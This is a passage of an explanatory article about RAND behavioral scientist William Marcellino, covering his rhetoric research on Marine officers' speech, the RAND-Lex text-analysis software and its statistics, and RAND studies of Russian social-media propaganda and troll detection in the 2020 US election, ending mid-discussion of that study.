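# William Marcellino: from the study of rhetoric to behavioral science and AI at RAND

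## Who is William Marcellino, and how did a scholar of rhetoric come to RAND?

William (Bill) Marcellino is a senior behavioral scientist at RAND, a US policy research organisation. He served in the US Marine Corps as an enlisted rifleman and as a tank officer, and earned a doctorate in rhetoric from Carnegie Mellon University in 2013. Much of his work uses computers to find patterns in collections of text too large for anyone to read. He helped build RAND-Lex, RAND's text-analysis software, and now directs the development of RAND's AI tools.

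Rhetoric is the study of how people use language to persuade and to act together. Aristotle sorted public speech by its purpose, and rhetoricians still use his terms. Deliberative speech argues over what a community should do, as in a legislature. Epideictic speech, such as a funeral oration, affirms a group's values through praise or blame. Marcellino combined rhetoric with the newer field of corpus linguistics, which studies language by counting and comparing patterns in large collections of real text, called corpora. He uses the counts to study stance, the attitude a text conveys through its wording, such as certainty, emotion or social closeness. A speaker who keeps saying "I know" takes a different stance from one who keeps saying "I think", and software can count both phrases.

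### Career

Few dates are available for much of Marcellino's career. Carnegie Mellon University's faculty page, *Bill Marcellino*, and the Poynter journalism institute's short biography, also titled *Bill Marcellino*, both mention his time in the Marines without giving the years. The Carnegie Mellon page also has "DC 2010" after his name, which is probably a class year at its Dietrich College and would mean he earned an earlier degree there.

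No source gives the year he joined RAND, but he was there within about two years of finishing his doctorate. His article *Revisioning Strategic Communication through Rhetoric and Discourse Analysis* went online on 30 December 2014 in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a military journal published by the US National Defense University. The author note in the printed version of early 2015 lists him as an associate behavioral and social scientist at RAND. He may have arrived sooner, since RAND's catalogue files another of his articles, *Talk Like a Marine*, under 2013, although the journal *Discourse Studies* printed it only in June 2014. He had become a senior behavioral scientist by the time he appeared on RAND's podcast *Call with the Experts* to discuss misinformation in the Israel-Hamas war, which began in October 2023.

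Marcellino's RAND post is the only one that a recent, dated source confirms. In *What to Expect from AI in 2026*, a RAND interview from February 2026, the interviewer says he came to RAND as a linguist and now oversees a growing set of specially built AI tools.

His teaching posts are less certain. His Carnegie Mellon and Poynter biographies both list him as a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, but the first gives his subject as text analytics and the second as policy analysis. (RAND has since begun to call the school the RAND School of Public Policy, as on its *Center Team* page.) Both also list him as a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, but neither is dated, so it is unclear whether he still teaches there. At Carnegie Mellon he is a lecturer in the Institute for Strategy & Technology, where he teaches a seminar on public policy research and a course on social media, technology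 and conflict. That listing was still online in December 2025.

RAND describes itself as a nonprofit institution that helps improve policy and decisions through research and analysis. It began in the 1940s as a project for the Army Air Forces, and the US armed services have been prominent among its clients ever since. RAND now also lists housing, schools and the cost of health care among its domestic priorities. Marcellino had written his dissertation on how officers come across to Congress and the public, which has practical consequences for RAND's military clients.

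### The study of Marine speech

Marcellino's dissertation, *Talk Like a Marine* (2013), combines computer analysis with fieldwork. He first used a computer to compare public speeches by Marine generals with general English, and found distinctive patterns that stayed the same whatever the audience.

Marcellino describes the sample in the endnotes to his *Joint Force Quarterly* article, which summarises this work. The sample consists of 34 on-the-record speeches that 13 senior Marine officers gave in 2010. Most are testimony to Congress, and the rest come from press sessions, town hall meetings and ceremonies. He judged 2010 a representative year because its issues ranged from routine matters, such as the education of enlisted Marines, to the fight over ending "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from military service.

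The software sorted words and short phrases into categories of style, 15 at the broadest level and 119 at the finest. For each category, Marcellino then used a bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the Marine speeches with FROWN, a standard corpus of American English. The test plots the texts' scores as one cumulative curve for each corpus and measures the widest gap between the two curves. The bootstrap resamples the texts many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that wide. Because the test compares the whole spread of scores, not just the average, it can detect features that appear evenly from speech to speech. On Marcellino's graph, the Marine speeches cluster tightly.

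He called the style "Marinetalk". Its speakers use the first person and draw on their own experience ("when I"). They use intensifiers ("every single"), sound sure of themselves ("certainly"), and seldom guess or give approximate numbers. They predict ("will be"), insist ("the need for"), and include the listener ("our", "partner with"). In Marcellino's account, they sound like very confident people telling others about a shared future and giving them positive reasons to want it. He did not expect this to surprise anyone who knew Marines, but he thought it needed explaining why the style varied so little.

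Using FROWN as the baseline weakens the result somewhat. Marcellino described it as covering both speech and writing, but its compilers built it from printed texts of the early 1990s. People in any profession use "I" and "right now" more often when they talk than when they write, and anyone who testifies about a budget will talk about the future. A comparison with Army generals, or with civilian officials before the same committees, would have separated the habits of Marines from the habits of witnesses, which the comparison with general English cannot do.

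To find out why the generals spoke this way even when it did not suit the occasion, Marcellino went to The Basic School, where the Marine Corps trains its new officers. He spent five months living, eating and training with a unit. He also interviewed Marines, and in the *Discourse Studies* article he analysed those interviews using appraisal theory, a framework for tracking how speakers judge people and things.

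His main contribution to rhetorical theory came out of this fieldwork. Marcellino argued that Marines practise epideictic in ordinary conversation, although its classic examples are formal and ceremonial. In these conversations, they argue for a ranking of values centred on comradeship. He traced their style of speech to those values. Marines try to make themselves safer as a group by learning to talk and act in ways that put the good of the group above the individual. The language they learn is future-oriented, inclusive, positive about values, and certain, and it helps large numbers of people stay united and coordinate. He added that Marines speak inventively and make their own choices, correcting an emphasis in earlier research on how institutions constrain speech.

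The same habits can work poorly outside the Corps. Certainty places the speaker above the listener as the expert on what duty requires. That went well in uncontested hearings, where the officers in the sample received friendly questions, thanks and praise. But when the subject was "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", members of Congress cross-examined them and countered their claims. An audience that has not yet agreed on a goal may not want to hear about a shared future, and a witness who concedes nothing can seem not to have considered the other side. Marcellino concluded that the officers were talking to civilians as they would to Marines, and that this seemed to limit how well they could argue.

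The evidence for that last step is thin. If the officers' style stayed constant while the subject changed, style alone cannot explain why some hearings went well and others badly. Showing that style did the damage would require comparing officers who argued the same contested position in different styles. Marcellino granted that the content of the argument and the politics of the people in the room also mattered. Cloud (2014) gives a reason to take that concession seriously. In *The Gay Warrior and the Untroubled Comrade*, another Carnegie Mellon dissertation in rhetoric, Cloud compared House Armed Services Committee hearings from 1993 and 2008 and documented a marked shift in public views of gay people in the military. Officers testified in 2010 amid that shift, and a more tentative tone might not have helped them much.

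Marcellino was the only observer in the fieldwork, and he knew The Basic School from inside, since every Marine officer passes through it. He could follow the jargon and notice which phrases mattered, but he was also more likely than an outsider to accept the Marines' explanation that they talk this way for the sake of comradeship and safety. The study did not measure whether units that talk this way are more cohesive or safer. The generals whose speeches he analyzed were also decades further into their careers than the lieutenants he lived with. They may have learned the style as young officers, as he proposed, or the Corps may tend to promote people who already speak that way, and five months at the school cannot settle which. The computer analysis depends less on one observer, because anyone with the 34 speeches and the software can repeat it.

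An article in Asia Times gives a different account of language in military training. It describes "kill talk", a loose set of verbal habits that deny the full humanity of the people on whom soldiers inflict violence. For example, drill instructors never use recruits' personal names. The article concerns enlisted recruits and Marcellino's fieldwork concerned officers, so the two accounts can both be true. But a study that starts from comradeship will tend to focus on how language helps the group and show less about how it affects people outside it.

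Marcellino showed the same preference for values over mechanisms in a second article on Marines. In *I Don't Think I Would Have Recovered*, Marcellino and Tortorello (2015) drew on ethnographic research to argue that resilience lies in what Marines do, not in their biology. They considered a Marine resilient if he or she could keep pursuing what mattered in a particular situation, so no general definition would fit every case. They wanted resilience training to teach the skills and concepts Marines need when something challenges their values, and they wanted medical interventions reserved for clinical patients. Ethnography can show that Marines understand their own recovery in these terms, but it is less suited to ruling out a biological component, which Marcellino and Tortorello did not set out to measure.

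### Advice on strategic communication

The *Joint Force Quarterly* article presented this work to military readers. It is about strategic communication, roughly the effort by a government or its armed forces to inform and influence audiences at home and abroad. Paul (2010) had already complained, in *"Strategic Communication" Is Vague*, that everyone assumed they meant the same thing by the term, and that the lack of an agreed vocabulary hid specific problems. Marcellino cited that complaint, along with worries about poor coordination between agencies and a shortage of real experts. He also pointed to two well-known failures, the "Shared Values" campaign of 2001 and the US response in 2012 to the anti-Islamic video "Innocence of Muslims".

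Marcellino blamed much of the trouble on a faulty model. The military had adopted the idea, from marketing and public relations, that a speaker crafts a message and delivers it to an audience, which is why officials talk of "controlling the narrative". He wanted to replace it with a model of conversation, in which speakers answer earlier statements, compete with the news and private talk, and anticipate replies. They need to understand their own habits of speech as well as the other side's. The theory would come from rhetoric and the methods from discourse analysis, the close study of language in actual use.

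Marinetalk was one of his two case studies. The other concerned a shooting in Afghanistan on 11 March 2013, when a man in Afghan uniform fired on American and Afghan forces. ISAF, the NATO-led coalition, reported two American deaths. The Taliban claimed 22 in a statement that repeatedly called the soldiers "crusade invaders". Marcellino thought the label mattered more than the casualty figure. He called the technique linguistic smuggling and explained it with an example from advertising. A listener can dispute the claim "These condos are luxurious". "These luxury condos are available for only a short time" puts the same claim in the subject of the sentence, where listeners expect settled facts.

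He then used stasis theory, which divides an argument into questions that people have to settle in order: whether a thing exists, what it is, how good or bad it is, what caused it, and what to do about it. ISAF was arguing about how many people had died, while the Taliban were arguing about what ISAF was. If it was defending an Islamic republic, Afghans should support it or at least leave it alone, but if it was an army of crusaders, they had a duty to resist. Accurate casualty figures could show that ISAF was honest, but not that it meant well.

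Marcellino's reading of this one exchange is persuasive, and he was careful not to claim too much for it. He acknowledged that there was little good data on how Afghans argue in public. The statement he analysed is also in English and came from a web forum, whereas most Afghans would have met Taliban messages in Pashto or Dari, where the label might be placed differently in the sentence.

He recommended that translators adapt a message's style of argument as well as its words. He held that Arabic speakers treat repetition as a sign of sincerity while Americans prefer brevity. This is a broad generalisation, which he supported with the two farewell videos of the man who bombed a US base at Khost in 2009. The Arabic version relies on rhythm and repetition, while the English one first establishes the bomber's virtue. He also urged the armed forces to study their own speech as closely as they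 study that of other cultures, and to hire language specialists as they had hired anthropologists. He thought they should start with the combatant commands, the regional headquarters that could track how local audiences responded to their messages.

A search on the article's title turns up no published reply. Two years after the article, Paul (2016), in *On Strategic Communications Today*, still found shortfalls and recommended more staff, better tools and commanders who routinely think about communication.

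One of Marcellino's proposals did shape his own career. He had suggested that software like the program he used on Marine speeches could analyse thousands of reactions to American messages across news and social media, and that engineers could adapt it to other languages. At RAND he met Zev Winkelman, a colleague who was approaching text from the computing side. RAND's *Big Data, Big Questions* describes how the two came in early and stayed late to write the first version of RAND-Lex.

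## How does his text-analysis method work?

Marcellino joined RAND in 2010, three years before he finished his doctorate, and shared an office there with Winkelman, who had left finance for national security work. According to RAND, the first version of RAND-Lex picked out words that appear more often in a collection of text than in a baseline. In a health care debate transcript, these might include "single-payer" and "Obamacare". They are seldom the most frequent words, which in English are always words like "the" and "of".

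By 2019 the suite could also measure stance, find themes and sort documents. In *Seniority in Writing Studies*, Marcellino (2019) explained each function to writing scholars and tried as many as he could on a book by senior members of their field. He treated language as having several layers (single words, the phrasing that carries style, and the themes a reader would recognise), each of which needs its own tests.

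### Distinctive words and word pairs

Keyness testing shows which words one corpus over- or under-uses compared with another. Here is an invented example. A word occurs 30 times in a target corpus of 10,000 words and 70 times in a comparison corpus of 90,000 words, which makes 100 occurrences in 100,000 words. If both corpora used the word at the same rate, the target would contain 10 of those occurrences and the comparison corpus 90. A statistic called log-likelihood measures how far the real counts depart from the expected ones:

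LL = 2 × [30 × ln(30/10) + 70 × ln(70/90)] ≈ 30.7

Marcellino set the threshold at 10.83. If the corpora did not really differ, chance would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand tests, so the word in the example passes easily. The full calculation also counts all the other words in each corpus, using a two-by-two table like the one in *A (half serious) keyness analysis* (2024), but including them here would add less than 0.05 to the score. It matters more in practice that the software tests every word in the corpus, because about ten out of 10,000 different words would pass the threshold by chance.

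Large corpora cause a different problem. Suppose a word occurs 1,010 times per million words in one corpus and 1,000 times per million in another. If each corpus has a million words, the log-likelihood is about 0.05, which is negligible. If each has a billion, it is about 50, far above the threshold, even though the word is still only 1% more common. As Marcellino put it, at very large numbers all differences are significant. Log-likelihood measures how strong the evidence is that a difference exists, so an analyst also needs an effect size to measure how big the difference is.

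RAND-Lex uses percent difference, where 0% means that both corpora use the word at the same rate. In the first example, the word makes up 0.3% of the target corpus and about 0.078% of the comparison corpus, so its rate is 286% higher in the target. Marcellino described the scale as running from -100% to +100%, but an ordinary percentage increase can exceed 100%. The software must therefore cap or rescale the figure in a way he did not explain.

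Neither number measures how evenly a word is spread, so a single chapter about hospitals could make "illness" a keyword for a whole book. *A (half serious) keyness analysis* covers one remedy, which is to run the test separately on each text and keep the words that are key in many of them.

The next step is to find collocates, words that occur near each other more often than chance predicts. RAND-Lex again uses log-likelihood to judge whether the link is real. To judge how strong it is, the software uses pointwise mutual information (PMI):

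PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each one. Suppose "terminal" occurs 100 times in a million words and "illness" 200 times. By chance, they would occur together 0.02 times. If they occur together 20 times, that is 1,000 times the expected number, and the PMI is about 10. Marcellino treated scores below 3, or eight times chance, as loose connections.

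PMI overstates the association between rare words. Two words that each occur once in a million words, side by side, score almost 20, even though the pairing may be an accident. Analysts usually set a minimum count to avoid this, and comparing PMI with the log-likelihood score also helps.

### Stance

The stance counts are based on DocuScope, which David Kaufer and Suguru Ishizaki began developing at Carnegie Mellon in 1998. According to Carnegie Mellon's *DocuScope* page, it originated in Kaufer's writing course, where students used it to see and criticise their own drafts. Kaufer spent about 20 years collecting and classifying the phrases in its dictionary, while Ishizaki designed the software.

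Earlier dictionaries of this kind listed a few thousand single words. Kaufer, Ishizaki and Cai (2016) report in *Analyzing the Language of Citation across Discipline and Experience Levels* that DocuScope's contains more than 50 million patterns, from 1 to 13 words long. Longer patterns matter because a phrase can reverse the sense of the words in it. For example, to "swear at" someone signals a bad relationship, while to "swear by" someone signals a good one. The software matches the words of a text against these patterns and adds one to the count for the corresponding category with each match.

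Marcellino's 2019 version of the dictionary had 121 of these categories, while his dissertation used 119. They belong to broader groups. Emotion, for example, includes anger, regret, fear and apology. RAND-Lex plots how much each document uses a category, then applies Tukey's test, which compares every pair of corpora while adjusting for the number of comparisons. Factor analysis, a second technique, identifies categories whose use rises and falls together. In the chapters on rhetoric and composition, it grouped negative emotion ("frustrated"), public vices ("racism") and references to language, which tended to appear together. Marcellino interpreted this combination and named it "critical complaint".

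Marcellino acknowledged that other programs already offered each of RAND-Lex's functions. RAND combined them on a single platform that people without training in statistics or programming could use. In the abstract of a keynote talk, *Making Text Analytics Accessible to Writing Faculty*, he said that too few people in the humanities could use such methods and described a pilot at the University of South Florida. From 2017, RAND also sold RAND-Lex subscriptions to outside researchers.

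RAND's other additions were more original. Marcellino and his colleagues guessed that DocuScope's categories would work in other languages, because people everywhere need to express doubt, show closeness or appeal to authority. They built Russian and Arabic dictionaries on the same plan, and by 2019 had begun one in Mandarin. They also added stance to the machine-learning functions, so the software could group documents by how they are written as well as by topic.

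The guess about other languages is reasonable, but a shared list of categories does not guarantee equally good dictionaries. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a better-known dictionary program from psychology. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), a study of language and depression, LIWC covered almost 96% of the words in the English interviews but only 72% to 83% in the Chinese material. The study therefore advises caution in comparing the languages. Marcellino's 2019 paper does not report coverage for Russian or Arabic.

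### Finding themes and sorting documents

Topic modelling looks for themes without a predefined list. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The algorithm infers the topics most likely to have produced the documents. It returns lists of words, and a person decides what each list is about. In Marcellino's example, French crime fiction, a researcher would expect to find a topic about private investigators but might not anticipate one about twilight.

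There are two ways to sort documents. In supervised classification, people first label a sample, for instance as complaints and compliments, and the algorithm finds which features go with each label so that it can label the rest. Unsupervised clustering groups documents without labels. RAND-Lex does this with its own version of k-means. Standard k-means places a chosen number of centre points among the documents, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In RAND-Lex, the user decides how much weight to give words and stance when measuring which centre is nearest.

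### The trial on a book

The book was *Talking Back*, a collection in which senior scholars of writing look back on their research and colleagues, most of them younger, respond. Marcellino divided its 22 chapters into four fields, with 13 on rhetoric and composition, five on general writing, and only two each on creative and professional writing. That was too little text for a topic model or supervised classification, so he used keyness, collocate and stance analysis, along with clustering.

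Many of the keywords were unsurprising. The general writing chapters used "assessment", "scoring" and "raters" unusually often, as one would expect of people who study writing tests. The creative writing group had only two chapters, so one text could easily dominate its results. The pair "useful presence", for example, came from a single chapter by a textbook publisher, who used it as the firm's motto. Keywords from such a small group are weak evidence about a whole field.

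For the clustering, Marcellino cut the book into 27 chunks of about 6,000 to 8,000 words each. He first clustered them by words alone and got what he called noise. He then weighted stance at 70% and words at 30%, and found two sensible clusters, one with six chunks, both from rhetoric and composition.

If the chunks followed the same proportions as the chapters, about 16 of the 27 came from rhetoric and composition, and six chunks drawn at random would all come from that field about 3% of the time. That would be mildly convincing for one cluster chosen in advance, but the clustering had three levels, which gave a single-field group several chances to appear, and Marcellino judged the result after seeing it. The successful weighting also followed a failed run, and he did not report results for weightings of 50% or 90%. No cluster emerged for any of the other three fields.

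Marcellino had helped design the software, and Norbert Elliot, who interpreted the results with him, had co-edited the book. These ties don't make the result wrong, and Marcellino offered it as an illustration rather than a proof. Testing whether stance improves clustering would require fixing the weighting beforehand, running the analysis on a collection with known categories, and scoring the clusters against those categories.

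Marcellino insisted that interpreting the output is a human task. In his best example, online discussion of New York City's proposed limits on large sugary drinks overused words about government, rights and privacy, and had few about science or medicine. Software can detect both patterns, but it takes someone who knows American politics to see that people were arguing about government overreach rather than health.

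He is right about this, but it leaves room for error, because a reader who knows the material well can find a meaning in almost any list. Marcellino read "hope", "illness" and "without" in the creative writing chapters as "the language of promise and loss", and he might have found an equally graceful reading for a different list. The best protection against this is that RAND-Lex lets the analyst click through from the totals to the highlighted passages. Proper use of this feature includes looking for both passages that fit the reading and passages that don't.

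### How well do stance dictionaries perform?

Literary scholars gave DocuScope a harder test years before Marcellino's paper. *Quantitative Formalism* (Allison, Heuser and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 36 nineteenth-century novels, divided into 12 groups of a single genre each. Michael Witmore, a Shakespeare scholar who had used DocuScope on the plays, received the groups without titles and had to find the three genres that each appeared in two groups. He matched two correctly. For the third, he paired gothic novels with historical novels, but the right answer was a close second. Witmore had hoped to fail, since he thought DocuScope worked on plays because of the constraints of the stage. His result was far better than guessing, although the task was easier because the novels were already grouped by genre.

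Then Matthew Jockers, another member of the team, classified the novels just as well using only 44 very common words and punctuation marks. Word counts can evidently capture much of a text's style if they include words like "had" and "which". Many text-mining programs discard such words, and Marcellino did not say whether his failed word-only run kept them. If it discarded them, he was comparing subject matter with style, and it would have been fairer to compare the stance dictionary with a short list of common words.

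DocuScope's makers have been clear about its limits. Kaufer and colleagues reanalysed academic writing that another researcher had coded by hand, and confirmed that humanities scholars cite more disputed claims than engineers do. But their counts showed little about how experts and beginners cite differently, which closer reading and interviews had revealed. They also noted that a dictionary-based method would misclassify the statement that a position "failed to reveal any flawed thinking", which is a compliment despite containing two negative words.

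Marcellino's own most informative test is *Bag-of-Words Algorithms Can Supplement Transformer Sequence Classification & Improve Model Interpretability* (Johnson and Marcellino, 2022), which combined stance with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. A small transformer turned each text into 768 numbers, and the dictionary turned it into 119 stance scores. Johnson and Marcellino joined the two lists and trained a simple classifier on the result. The test scores below are for texts held back from training and run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting.

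| Task | Stance alone | Transformer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian troll accounts | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| Ironic Amazon reviews | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.512 |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.659 |

The combination performed best each time, but two of the gains are small. The Amazon test used only about 250 reviews and a single random split, so a difference of 0.019 could easily be luck. The troll result looks better, with roughly ten fewer mistakes in a test set with about 105 troll accounts. Johnson and Marcellino suggested that trolls' language is mostly persuasion, which stance captures well, and that stance helps more with longer texts. Text length may account for much of the gain, because the troll texts averaged about 1,000 words and transformers of this kind take in only a few hundred at a time. The dictionary may have covered text that the transformer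 never processed.

On a fourth task, sorting comments by which conspiracy theory they concerned, the transformer was more than 95% accurate and the stance dictionary was 87% accurate. Adding stance to the transformer made almost no difference. Johnson and Marcellino argued that the dictionary's errors were useful. It often confused comments about aliens with comments about COVID-19, which suggested to them that the two groups write in similar ways. They added that each theory might appeal to believers in the other. That claim needs evidence about the believers, since people who write alike can still disagree.

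Marcellino drew a broader argument from this work in *Public policy research applications of DocuScope's linguistic taxonomy* (2023), his chapter for a book about DocuScope. He held that computer scientists had concentrated on counting words and measuring their distance and context, which is a good way to study meaning, but had paid less attention to what people do with language, such as reassuring, insisting or distancing themselves. Rhetoricians had long studied this, and DocuScope put their theory into a form that a computer could use. He therefore called humanistic knowledge a valuable and necessary complement to technical advances.

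His results support "valuable" better than "necessary", because transformers pick up a good deal of style without anyone supplying a theory of it, as the conspiracy comments showed. The stronger case for the dictionary is that people can understand it. A classifier that relies on "fear" or "uncertainty" gives an analyst something to check and explain to a client, whereas the transformer's 768 numbers have no names. The tests in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* also support this. The LIWC dictionary added little stable predictive power, but its categories still helped researchers describe how the groups differed.

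### What LLMs have changed

Marcellino wanted people who could not program to be able to analyse text at scale. Since 2025, LLMs have brought that much closer in a different way. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) describes how linguists can label examples in a corpus by giving an LLM instructions in ordinary language. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) has an AI agent choose the searches, interpret the results and form new hypotheses. When the agent was used to repeat two published studies on a different corpus, its results were close to the originals. The agent therefore did some of the interpretation that Marcellino had reserved for people, although researchers still chose the studies and judged how closely the results matched.

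An LLM can also handle the compliment about flawed thinking, since it takes the whole sentence into account, but it is less consistent than a dictionary, which gives the same count every time on any machine. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), keyword counts are trivially easy to repeat but usually measure the wrong thing. LLM labels can change with the model and version, and *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that this can change a study's statistical results. The paper proposes counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same spread of results, even if the output isn't identical.

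How consistently an LLM labels text depends on the category. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five LLMs labelled the same songs repeatedly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their consistency was 0.72 to 0.83 for self-esteem but only 0.47 to 0.68 for seeking recognition. Stance categories probably differ in the same way, so a researcher who replaced DocuScope with an LLM would have to check each category separately.

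DocuScope itself has moved towards machine learning. Brown (2026), in *DocuScope Corpus Analysis & Concordancer*, replaced fixed-phrase matching with trained language-processing models that apply the same rhetorical categories. The program is free and open-source, requires no programming, and records the software version and settings so that others can repeat an analysis. About 500 first-year students at Carnegie Mellon use it each semester. It now gives writing teachers much of the access that Marcellino wanted to provide through RAND-Lex, and it includes optional, experimental AI features.

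LLMs have also changed the texts that such methods analyze. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with an LLM contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. A count of first-person stance may now partly measure which writers used an LLM. Counting methods can also help detect this problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how far a model's style departs from human writing, using the normal variation between consecutive passages by people as a baseline. Anyone who repeated Marcellino's study of Marine generals today would need a similar check, because the first person was one of the main features of the style he found.

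## What did he and his colleagues find with it?

In several RAND studies, Marcellino and his colleagues used text analysis to look for organised persuasion on social media. He wrote three of them with Todd Helmus, a RAND behavioral scientist who studies disinformation and violent extremism, and other researchers. Helmus is listed first on a 2018 report on Russian propaganda in Eastern Europe, and Marcellino is listed first on later reports on the 2020 US election and on conspiracy theories.

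The approach began with a 2016 RAND report that Marcellino did not write. In it, Bodine-Baron, Helmus, Magnuson and Winkelman studied Arabic-language discussion of ISIS on Twitter. They grouped accounts by who mentioned whom, then compared the groups' vocabulary. This separated supporters of ISIS from supporters of the Syrian rebels and from Sunni and Shia nationalists. RAND calls this combination of methods community lexical analysis.

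### Russian influence in Eastern Europe

Helmus, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2018), in *Russian Social Media Influence*, wanted to know who was spreading pro-Russian propaganda in former Soviet states and how common its language had become. They could not tell in advance which search terms would find it, so they collected 22.8 million Russian-language tweets on all subjects, posted between May and July 2016 by 512,143 accounts in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus, Ukraine and Moldova.

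The team drew a network with a link wherever one account mentioned or retweeted another. An algorithm then found 7,773 groups of accounts that were more closely linked to each other than to everyone else. That was too many to examine, so the team ran the algorithm again on the groups themselves and got two large blocs, one of everyday talk and one more political. RAND-Lex listed the distinctive words and word pairs of ten groups in the political bloc, and a Russian linguist worked out what each group talked about. Some were sports fans or followers of Russian pop music, but two were on opposite sides of the conflict in Ukraine. The pro-Russian group had 40,942 accounts and overused hashtags such as #CrimeaIsOurs. The pro-Ukrainian group had 38,783 accounts and often cited projects that expose Russian propaganda.

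The network analysis separated the two camps, and the language analysis identified them as pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian. Mentioning an account did not always mean agreeing with it. The pro-Ukrainian accounts mentioned the pro-Russian ones 3.6 times each on average, compared with 2.2 times in the other direction, perhaps because Ukrainian activists were calling out propaganda.

The team then used resonance analysis to measure how common the pro-Russian group's language was elsewhere. The software scores each word's keyness for the group, then averages the scores over everything a user writes. The first version did not separate the camps well, because people arguing about the same war sound more like each other than like the general public. The team therefore counted a user as a match only if the user passed two tests. The first picks out users who talk about the conflict unusually often,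 and the second checks whether their wording leans towards the pro-Russian side.

Helmus and colleagues applied the tests to eight panels of 2,200 to 2,600 users each, using tweets from August 2015 to May 2016. About 20% of users in Crimea and 15% in Donetsk matched, compared with barely 10% in Minsk and generally below 5% in Kyiv and Riga.

To check the method, a Russian-language expert rated 60 accounts without knowing how the software had labelled them. On a five-point scale for pro-Russian propaganda, the accounts that matched averaged 4.0, and no other group averaged more than 1.6. The team estimated that 71% of its positive predictions and 90% of its negative predictions were correct. But only 15 of the 60 accounts were matches, so the first figure could easily be off by 20 points. Mistakes also make up a larger share of matches where real supporters are rare, so that share was probably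 higher in Riga than in Crimea. The difference between the two places is therefore more reliable than the percentage for either one.

These results show where people wrote like pro-Russian activists, but not whether propaganda had persuaded them to. Russia had controlled Crimea since 2014, and many people there may have held such views before they saw any tweets. The team proposed the method as a way to gauge propaganda's impact, assuming that people who share the activists' language also share their beliefs. But measuring impact would require comparing similar people who had and had not seen the propaganda.

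Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of matching users rose in all eight places between April and May 2016, by five or six percentage points in Crimea and Minsk and by two or three in most of the others. This could reflect a propaganda push, but it could also reflect Russia's celebration on 9 May of its victory in the Second World War, a subject the pro-Russian group talked about a lot.

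The team could not say how many of the pro-Russian accounts had state backing. A bot-detection program classified 8% of a sample of them as bots, compared with 5% of the pro-Ukrainian sample. Most of the pro-Russian accounts were therefore probably run by people, but the program cannot distinguish sincere supporters from paid ones. Twitter users were also a minority in the region. According to figures the team cited, 14% of people in Ukraine used Twitter, while 66% used the Russian network VKontakte.

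The team based its advice largely on interviews with more than 40 officials and regional experts. It recommended teaching media literacy and offering Russian speakers better programmes to watch. It also warned that heavy-handed anti-Russian messages could backfire (RAND, 2018). Helmus presented the work to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in August 2018, in testimony also called *Russian Social Media Influence*.

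### The 2020 US election

In October 2020, a month before the presidential election, Marcellino, Johnson and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*. They reported "convincing evidence of a coordinated effort, likely foreign" to influence the vote through Twitter. They analyzed 2.2 million tweets about the election, posted by 630,391 accounts between 1 January and 6 May. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services sponsored the work.

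The team was looking for trolls, which it defined as fake personas spreading extreme partisan messages. Its training data included tweets from genuine American partisans and from about 800 accounts that the US government had identified as Russian trolls in the 2016 election. The team combined each account's tweets into bundles of up to 800 words and trained several models to tell the trolls from the partisans. One model added stance to a transformer. Another instead added metadata (the numbers of accounts followed, followers and retweets).

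Test scores again run from 0 to 1. The test set had 70,389 bundles, of which 4,014 came from trolls.

| Model | Test score | False alarms | Missed troll bundles | 2020 accounts labelled as trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 0.80 | 1,746 | 188 | 26% |
| Stance alone | 0.81 | 1,676 | 124 | 54% |
| Transformer and stance | 0.97 | 214 | 52 | 47% |
| Transformer and metadata | 0.58 | 4,898 | 336 | 10% |

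The combination of transformer and stance did best by far. As in Johnson and Marcellino's troll test, text length may explain part of the gain, because the transformer processed only about the first 160 words of each bundle.

The same model then labelled nearly half of the 2020 accounts as trolls, which is not believable. The team explained that the training data included everything the 2016 trolls had tweeted, while the 2020 data included only tweets about the election, a subject on which many ordinary partisans sound like trolls. The team therefore chose the model with metadata, whose scores were spread in a similar way in both sets of data. Marcellino and colleagues said this model performed "at a slightly lower level", which understates a drop from 0.97 to 0.58. More than half of the accounts it flagged as trolls in the test were not trolls. The model behind the main troll results also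 did not use the stance method, Marcellino's speciality, although the team said the other models led to almost the same conclusions.

The team used the model to rank accounts by how troll-like they were, inspected 130 of the highest-ranked by hand, and reported that all but two looked like trolls. These accounts posted only about politics, wrote little of their own and retweeted around the clock. One had tweeted 2,846 times in a week, or about once every four minutes.

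The check's finding that the accounts retweeted constantly adds little, because the model had already used the number of retweets to choose them. The team's descriptions of the check also conflict. In the technical appendix, the team said there appeared to be a significant number of false positives, including an account that Twitter had verified.

The team also found many "superconnectors", accounts that followed more than 4,500 others and had fewer than 1.2 followers for each account they followed. These made up 21% of the pro-Trump community and 11% of the pro-Biden one, compared with 2.4% of accounts in a comparison sample about sport, films and games. The team considered this suspicious because such accounts can spread a message quickly. But real partisans who follow each other to build an audience would produce the same pattern.

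High troll scores were also most common in the pro-Trump community, at 8.1% of accounts, compared with 4.0% in the pro-Biden community. The team defined a high score as one in the top 5% of the whole sample, so some accounts would have had high scores even with no trolls in the sample. The percentages can show where troll-like accounts clustered, but not how many trolls there were.

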